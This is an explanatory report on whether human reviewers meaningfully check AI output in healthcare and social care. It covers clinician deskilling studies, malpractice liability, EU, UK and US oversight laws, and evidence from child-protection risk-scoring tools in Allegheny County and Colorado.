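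Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software, 795 in the three months or so before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of the software made them less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI help.

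The study did not assign anyone at random, and more than the software changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been working faster, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that would not correct for a faster pace.

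Colonoscopies done with the software in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software was introduced. If the doctors had lost skill, the software made up only half of the loss. But a change in the patients or the pace of work would also have lowered both rates.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. The centres that started with the highest rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so most of the missed growths were probably less dangerous ones.

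Two other studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced ones, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's share differed significantly between the first and last phases.

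Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also measured unaided work while AI was in use. The study's centre put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection in the rooms without the software did not decline, and the endoscopists who were good at finding adenomas at the start improved.

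Neither study settles the question. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so it could miss a decline in detecting only small polyps. Endoscopists also improve with practice over several years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the team behind the three-year study included developers of the software. Still, the later studies followed endoscopists for longer than the Polish one did, and they make a large and lasting loss seem less likely. The colonoscopy studies also provide little evidence about skills that clinicians might lose by letting an LLM write their notes or list their diagnoses, and such a loss could take years to appear.

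### Blame and liability

A clinician who checks the AI and disagrees also has to consider the legal consequences of being wrong. Malpractice law generally asks whether a doctor departed from the customary standard of care. AI is not yet in customary use, so the standard is unsettled. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a clinician may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

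A doctor who dismisses a correct warning leaves a record showing that the software raised the problem and the doctor ignored it, while a doctor who follows wrong advice can point to a tool that the hospital supplied. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how potential jurors judge doctors who use AI. They had 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who received an AI's recommendation on a drug dose and whose patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting its advice lowered the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in the same way.

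In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on flags they believe are false.

Following the AI can also expose a clinician to liability. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist warns that clinicians who accept an AI's output without asking whether it suits the patient may bear some responsibility for a bad result. If the clinician relied on the prompt and ignored the patient's history, test results and examination, the patient's side could have a very strong argument. In *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*, the neurologist Philip Gorelick says that emergency clinicians are likely to be liable for their decisions whatever the tool recommended. The threat of a lawsuit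 can therefore encourage careful review as well as discourage overrides. Mock jurors answer questions about a short fictional case without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as they would in a trial, and their answers do not show whether fear of liability changes what doctors do.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

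The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way responsibility can fall on a person, such as a reviewer, who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

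Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford, and colleagues applied a similar idea to medicine in 2024 with the term "liability sink". They warn that a clinician may bear legal liability for an AI-influenced decision even when the system was a major cause of the harm. A white paper from the University of York and its partners repeated the warning in 2025 and, as Today Headline reported, called for changes to product liability before AI tools make recommendations to clinicians. Contracts can make this worse. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that some developers' disclaimers shift liability to users, and suggests that hospitals negotiate around them.

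Making the person who signs liable can indirectly encourage rubber-stamping, because the organisation that sets the caseload then has less reason to pay for the time that proper checking takes.

### Whom the public blames

People still blame hospitals. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people judged a hospital after medical care had injured a patient. In the first, 299 people, nearly all from the UK, held the hospital most responsible when AI worked alone, less when a doctor and AI worked together, and least when a doctor worked alone.

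The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for doctors to work with AI. Cambridge Judge Business School describes "autonomous" collaboration as leaving the main task to the AI, with limited oversight by the doctor. In "sequential" collaboration, the AI produces an output and the doctor then reviews it or builds on it. In "interactive" collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input. Higher scores in the table mean a stronger reaction against the hospital.

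| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Sequential collaboration, the usual human-in-the-loop arrangement, did not significantly reduce any of the three reactions compared with AI alone. Interactive collaboration reduced complaints and the responsibility attributed to the hospital to levels not significantly different from those for a doctor alone, but its effect on legal action was not statistically significant. These are reactions to imagined events, and people who say they would sue often don't. Choi and colleagues measured only reactions to the hospital, so the results do not show how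 much blame the reviewing doctor would receive.

The results give hospitals a reason to have doctors do more than sign off. But participants knew only what they read about the doctor's role, so a hospital could get the same leniency by describing a cursory review as a collaboration. That would cost far less than giving doctors time to make an independent assessment.

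## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

Most legal duties around human review fall on organisations. A manufacturer has to build software that a clinician can override, a hospital has to choose someone competent to oversee it, and an insurer has to have a doctor make the decision to refuse cover. A clinician who signs AI output without reading it may face a negligence claim or professional discipline, but usually breaks no rule about AI. The practical test of each law is therefore whether the organisation is in breach when a clinician does this.

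### The EU's AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The compliance guide *The EU AI Act* lists diagnostic imaging tools, clinical decision support and triage algorithms among these systems.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names, to disregard or reverse any output, and to stop the system. A provider would breach Article 14 by selling a triage tool whose ratings nurses cannot change, or by giving them no way to learn that it performs badly on children.

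These duties require providers to make oversight possible, so a provider has still complied if a radiologist can override every flag and never does. Awareness of automation bias may also achieve little, since AI errors still misled the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for a cancer diagnosis.

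Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital would breach this by giving the job to a junior doctor who needs permission to override the tool, or to a nurse who had not been trained for it. The Act does not define "support". It might include enough time, in which case an impossible caseload would be a breach. Fines for breaching the duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies, which include many hospitals.

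These duties do not yet apply to hospitals. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that decides who qualifies for public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a category that includes most diagnostic software. Systems already on the market may be exempt for longer, because the Act generally applies to them only once their design changes significantly.

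### How a signature can remove a patient's rights

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The rules are tighter when the decision uses health data.

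Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight can therefore weaken a patient's claim to an explanation.

Suppose software refuses a patient's referral to a pain clinic. If the refusal is sent automatically, the patient can ask for a human to reconsider it and for information about how the software works. If a clerk clicks "confirm" without reading the refusal, the clinic can claim that a person made the decision. The patient is then worse off than with no reviewer, because they lose the protections for automated decisions without gaining anything from the review.

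Regulators have long rejected the claim that a person made a decision when that person only signed it off. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes guidance that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. In law, then, a clerk's approval should not count as human review if the clerk did not check the recommendation. It is hard for the patient to find out that the clerk did not check. The GDPR requires the clinic to be able to show that it complied, but someone has to ask for that evidence first.

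In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person approve a computer's output. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had not refused the loan and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

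By the same reasoning, a medical risk score could be an automated decision if clinicians nearly always follow it. The court did not set a threshold, but in the SCHUFA case a low score led to refusal almost every time. Where clinicians accept most of a tool's recommendations, a court would need evidence of how the clinicians reached their decisions, since a high acceptance rate does not prove deference. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial, who fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, would be well outside the ruling.

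Article 86 of the AI Act gives its own right to an explanation, even when the decision is not solely automated. Ankolekar thinks the Act gives patients a legal basis to demand explanations of AI-driven recommendations. In the 2024 text, though, Article 86 covers only the Act's list of stand-alone uses, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare. Software that marks tumours on scans is not on that list. It is high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient who received a wrong diagnosis from it would not have this right.

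### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox describes this in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

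The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, published a draft interpretation on 31 March 2026. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
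- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision they make about a person, because occasional spot checks leave the decisions in between unreviewed. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, an earlier version of the guidance, focused mainly on whether someone reviewed the decision before it took effect and had discretion to change it. The important additions in the later guidance are training, the underlying data and the record.

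Knight's example of an insurer's reviewer, who studies the complex cases and approves the rest as a batch, would fail this test in Britain. Rubber-stamping is not itself illegal there, but it turns the batch into automated decisions, so the insurer must tell people about them and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this intervention, which happens after the decision at the person's request, from human involvement before the decision.

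The classification matters more in healthcare because the relaxed rules do not extend to health data. An organisation can base a solely automated decision on health data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest. If a hospital meets neither condition and its staff approve the software's refusals without properly reviewing them, it would be automating decisions without the legal power to do so.

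The draft is less clear about how thorough a review must be. Its example of sufficient involvement is a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from a clocking-in system. The example leaves out what the manager checked or could have found, so an employer might think a glance at the screen is enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. The ICO put the draft out for consultation and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice.

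Not every harmful AI output is a decision in this sense. The false diabetes entry in the London man's record probably isn't, so he would have to rely on his separate right to have inaccurate data corrected. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths for public bodies, notes that wider data protection law often requires human review even where these articles don't apply, and that the review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

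### The American exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, the main federal rule concerns what software makers show to clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some clinical decision support software is not a medical device, so its maker does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must work from medical information and must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also support or give recommendations to a health professional, and let them "independently review the basis" of each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on it.

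FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how a maker can meet this last condition. The software or its labelling should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it was built on and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should show the patient's relevant details and point out any that are missing. One example is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient matches their criteria.

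The FDA does not allow the exemption for urgent decisions, since a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can avoid FDA oversight, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours can't. The FDA reasons that urgency increases automation bias, although experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". For other decisions, the FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training", but a GP with a long queue of test results may have no more time for each than a doctor in an emergency.

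The revision also relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single answer. The FDA still holds that software offering one specific recommendation directs the clinician's judgment and is therefore a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under those conditions, a program may now recommend one particular antibiotic. This suits medicine, where there is often one right answer, but it may make review weaker because the clinician only has to accept an option instead of choosing one from a list. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made its January changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

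The exemption from device authorisation depends on whether the maker intends the software to let doctors review the basis of its recommendations. A company that hides that basis may therefore be selling an unauthorised device, but a doctor who never opens the explanation breaks no rule. Explanations may not help much even when doctors read them, as Jabbour and colleagues found with a biased model.

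### State laws on insurance denials

American states have regulated the reviewer more directly, especially in insurance, where patients have challenged insurers' use of algorithms to refuse care. By the end of 2025, 21 states had passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare, according to Mondaq's *The State Of AI Regulation In Healthcare* (2026).

California's SB 1120 bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. The insurer must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024).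 An insurer would breach the law if its software issued these denials, or if its doctor signed them without considering the file. The law does not stop the doctor from giving the AI's output great weight after reading the file.

Arizona's rule is shorter and stricter on this point. *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must "exercise independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version would have prohibited using AI to deny claims. The final law doesn't mention AI, so it also prohibits a director from relying solely on a junior colleague's recommendation. This general wording may also protect the law from a federal challenge,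 because in December 2025 the White House directed agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

A reviewer's duties depend on the wording of each state's law. Utah has adopted Arizona's wording, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Iowa's 2026 law requires a qualified person to make denials and the review organisation to attest in writing to that person's qualifications. Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) contrasts proposals from early 2026 in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania. Oklahoma's bill would require a qualified human to review each determination, but would let them rely on the AI's output. Pennsylvania's bills would require the reviewer to read the records, document the assessment and exercise judgment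 independent of the AI before any refusal.

California's AB 1979 covers care rather than insurance, and the legislature weakened its oversight requirement before passing it. The April 2026 version would have required hospitals and clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on decision support software, and that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). By July, the Medical Board reported, they only had to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgment. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026 (listed as Chapter 854 in the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*). A clinic where doctors could disagree with the software but never did would have breached the April version but would probably comply with the final one.

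### What happens if nobody reads the output

The table shows how each rule applies to the same situation, in which a qualified reviewer with the power to override an AI's output approves it unread.

| Rule | Effect of an unread approval |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No breach if the system's design allowed proper oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | A breach only if the hospital failed on competence, training, authority or support |
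| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision may count as solely automated, which restores the patient's rights |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision counts as solely automated, and is unlawful if it lacks the safeguards or a permitted basis for using health data |
| FDA exemption | No effect |
| California SB 1120 | The insurer is in breach if the output was a denial |
| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer is in breach if the output was a denial |
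| California AB 1979 | Probably no breach |

Compliance depends on what the reviewer did in the individual case only under the data protection rules and the insurance laws. The insurance laws apply only to denials, so an insurer may approve claims automatically. This is reasonable because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated.

Even these rules are hard to enforce, because the log does not show whether anyone read the file. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the software, and the ICO expects a record of the reviewer's part, but a hurried reviewer can fill in that record too. An inspector would learn more from how long reviews take or whether reviewers catch planted errors. None of these rules requires an organisation to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. The FDA comes closest, since its guidance says developers may need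 usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools respectable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. He found that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could adopt the tool.

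The argument applies less fully to medicine than to government. Regulators examine many medical devices before hospitals can buy them, so the devices' legitimacy does not rest on the reviewer alone. The argument applies best where a product avoids such scrutiny because of the reviewer, as with the FDA's exemption and the MHRA's treatment of software that drafts letters for a clinician to check. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises law professor Nicholson Price's related worry that clinicians are poorly placed to catch faulty models because they know too little about AI, are prone to automation bias, and are rushed, most of all in hospitals with little money.

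One reply is that poor oversight can be improved. The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable, and criticises the AI Act for giving little guidance on making them effective. He proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail. They would have to justify their decisions, share some decisions with others, serve limited terms and answer to courts. Like Green, Laux wants institutions to stop taking the reviewer's competence for granted. They differ over what to do until there is evidence that oversight works. Green would hold the tool back, while a legislator who keeps the oversight requirement accepts imperfect review in the meantime.

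Green's first premise also needs qualifying in medicine, where reviewers do catch some errors, as radiologists did in the German screening study. But no mandate requires a test of whether the benefit of catching those errors outweighs the harm of rejecting good advice.

The other reply is that a mandate can help patients even if the reviewer catches few errors, because it makes someone answerable. Under SB 1120, a doctor whose patient has been refused treatment can call the professional responsible and dispute the refusal. This helps only if the doctor has time to call and the person who answers is willing to reconsider.

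## Is deference to AI a greater risk in social care than in medicine?

Deference to AI could plausibly be a greater risk in social care than in medicine, but most studies of social workers have found little of it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from child protection, where workers decide in teams or under a supervisor and can read a family's records. Care workers, who help people wash, eat and take their medicines, often have neither advantage, and these studies don't cover them. The notes AI now writes for social workers are a different problem, because errors in them have already reached official records.

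### A pain score at three in the morning

Suppose a care home uses an app that scores pain in residents whose dementia stops them describing it. On a night shift, a care worker checks on a man who has been restless since supper. She thinks he winces when she turns him, but the app gives a low score. If she accepts the score and it is wrong, he may lie until morning with a broken hip.

A hospital nurse with the same doubt could ask a doctor to examine him, and an X-ray would probably settle the matter. The care worker cannot order a test and has no specialist in the building. To overrule the app, she has to ring an out-of-hours doctor and explain why she, with no clinical training, disagrees with software that her employer bought for this purpose. She may also be looking after a whole corridor alone, and heavy workloads encourage rubber-stamping in any sector.

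No test exists for many social care judgments, such as whether a parent will neglect a child or whether an old man is safe living alone. The person who makes a wrong judgment may also never find out. Grimon and Mills (2025) explain in *Better Together?* that when a US child protection agency decides not to investigate a report, the family often never learns that anyone made one. A worker who accepted a falsely low risk score may hear of the child again only if someone else reports the family.

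Fear of blame probably makes social workers more reluctant to override a high risk score than a low one. After a child's death, an inquiry will ask why nobody acted on a high score, but few people will ask why the agency visited a high-scoring family if it found nothing wrong.

Regulation offers less protection too. Medical-device rules cover most diagnostic software but not a score for a child's risk of neglect, which has no medical purpose. Guidance is also patchy. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned two studies of AI in 2025. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature, and *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* (Rothera and Macdonald, 2025) gathered the views of social workers, employers, educators and AI experts. England had no national framework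 for using AI in social work. Some employers promoted generative AI and gave guidance on it, some allowed it without guidance, and others banned it from work with the public. Few people understood that commercial models can be biased, and educators worried that over-reliance would erode professional judgment. In the United States, a survey of 1,179 people by the Moritz Center (2026) at the University of Texas also found that AI was becoming routine in social work, with little clear guidance on using it ethically.

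### Reasons to expect resistance

Social workers' professional culture may work against deference. *Innovation, AI and social work practice* (2026), a post on the British government blog Social Work with Adults, urges them to keep "a healthy dose of caution and the professional curiosity we are so known for". Professional curiosity means looking further instead of accepting the first account. The post celebrates the profession during Social Work Week, so it is better evidence of how social workers see themselves than of what they do.

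Social care practitioners know things that databases leave out. One practitioner interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) described checking on a home visit whether there was food in the fridge, whether the electricity was on and whether the carpet was sticky. Supervision adds a second opinion, since a manager or team usually discusses serious decisions.

The care worker on the night shift also has some of this knowledge. If she has turned the same man in bed every night for a year, she may recognise his wince better than a hospital nurse who met him that afternoon. She has reason to doubt the app but may lack the standing to act on her doubt.

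### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

An American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare by 2021. Researchers have paid particular attention to Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone rings the hotline about a child, a call screener gathers the facts and runs the tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's past contact with child welfare, the courts and other public services. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the tool scores a child's risk of entering foster care at 18 or more, it labels the investigation mandatory, but the supervisor can override the label.

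A software fault misread parts of the records, often returning a zero where there should have been an entry, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions in 11,802 referrals. The fault allowed a rare test of oversight outside the laboratory, because deliberately introducing such errors into real child protection cases would be unethical.

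Staff did not always follow the scores, and they could tell wrong labels from right ones to some extent, though not very well. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault. Since the 66% includes the faulty labels, staff overrode 43% of the wrong labels and fewer than 34% of the right ones.

Scores that were too low misled staff much less. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. The results support their judgment, because the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated.

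Staff were worse at noticing inflated scores. Outside the top band, they showed little sign of treating families with inflated scores differently from families who had correctly received the same scores. This fits the idea that fear of missing a child at risk makes people readier to question a low score than a high one, although De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test this explanation. The families harmed are those who go through an unnecessary investigation.

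The tool did influence decisions. Before it was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all referrals, so the change was in which families they chose.

This fault was comparatively easy to catch because staff could open the same records and see the correct entries. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, as did the staff having learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Staff who joined later learned the job with a score on the screen. The recalculated score is also only what the model should have displayed. If the model misjudges a family whose records it has read correctly, staff cannot find the mistake by checking those records.

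### Did staff correct the tool's racial disparity?

A correctly calculated score can still treat groups unequally. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues examined this in Allegheny County by asking what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. The county then sent them better data. The table gives the corrected figures from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). These figures cover reports that staff could choose whether to investigate.

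| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Hypothetical rule: investigate every high score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Following every high score would have more than doubled the gap. But the gap was about the same before the county had a tool, so these figures do not show that staff set out to correct it. They may have kept judging families much as before. The hypothetical rule would also have led to investigations of 58% of all the children, a higher share than staff investigated in either group, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a different gap.

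Some staff had reasons for discounting the data behind the scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Such a worker may narrow a racial gap without thinking about race.

Cheng and colleagues originally calculated that following the tool alone would have been more accurate than the staff's decisions (51.0% to 46.5%). With the corrected data it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%), and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. Accuracy is hard to define here because the tool predicts foster care, and children seldom enter foster care without an investigation. If a wrong high score prompts an investigation, it can help bring about the placement that makes the score look right. Staff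 who judge the tool by its results may then trust it too much.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the same county. How much these staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about a family beyond the data, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, and whether its prediction matched what they had to decide. The tool predicts future events such as foster care, while a screener has to judge whether the current allegation calls for a visit.

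Organisational pressure also affected how much staff relied on the score, which is consistent with the argument for greater deference. The mandatory label is one visible example, since supervisors have to go through an override process only if they disagree with it. Even so, the tool still caused tension for many of the staff after about five years of use. The study covered 13 people in one office, and researchers watched some of them work, which may have encouraged them to weigh each case more openly than usual.

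### A trial in Colorado

The best evidence that child protection workers can benefit from a score without deferring to it comes from a trial by Grimon and Mills in a large Colorado county. It covered 4,681 children reported to the agency between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove a child from home within two years. For the other families, the screen showed no score.

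Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about as many families with the tool as without it, and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Yet children whose teams had the tool went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Simple deference can't explain the improvement, because teams that deferred would have investigated more high-scoring families.

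The teams could already look up nearly everything behind the tool's score, which did not use the latest allegation. Grimon and Mills analysed notes of the teams' discussions and think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation and for changes in the family's circumstances. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where teams had expressed uncertainty.

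The evidence of benefit is promising but not conclusive. The main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not the combined index. Hospital visits are an indirect measure of abuse, since many children's injuries are accidents. The trial belongs to a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who also led the tool's development.

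The county had made it difficult for workers to defer to the score. Before the trial, its teams studied examples of cases they should not decide by the score. For instance, a child with no previous contact with the agency might score low, but state law requires an investigation if the allegation is clearly one of sexual abuse. A supervisor led each meeting and the team had to agree unanimously, so a worker inclined to accept the score would have had to persuade several colleagues.

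Workers in nearby Douglas County took even less notice of a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings about 207 reports. In some cases, the team could see a score. The researchers found only two cases where workers changed their decision because of a high score. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past or missed the context. The transcripts cannot show whether these were good reasons or convenient ones. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when workers had had little time to come to depend on it.

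### What practitioners say about themselves

Snow asked 13 practitioners in children's services how they used three decision tools, one American and two British. Nine described combining the tool with their own judgment, five described ignoring it and one described deferring to it, with two people counted in two groups. The one who deferred was using a simple rule-based tool, not an AI. When Snow presented her with a fictional child who had raised no concerns in person but had five warning flags, she said she would investigate immediately. Snow thinks this may have been caution rather than trust in the tool. Dropping a concern because of a low score would be a clearer sign of deference, and nobody described doing so.

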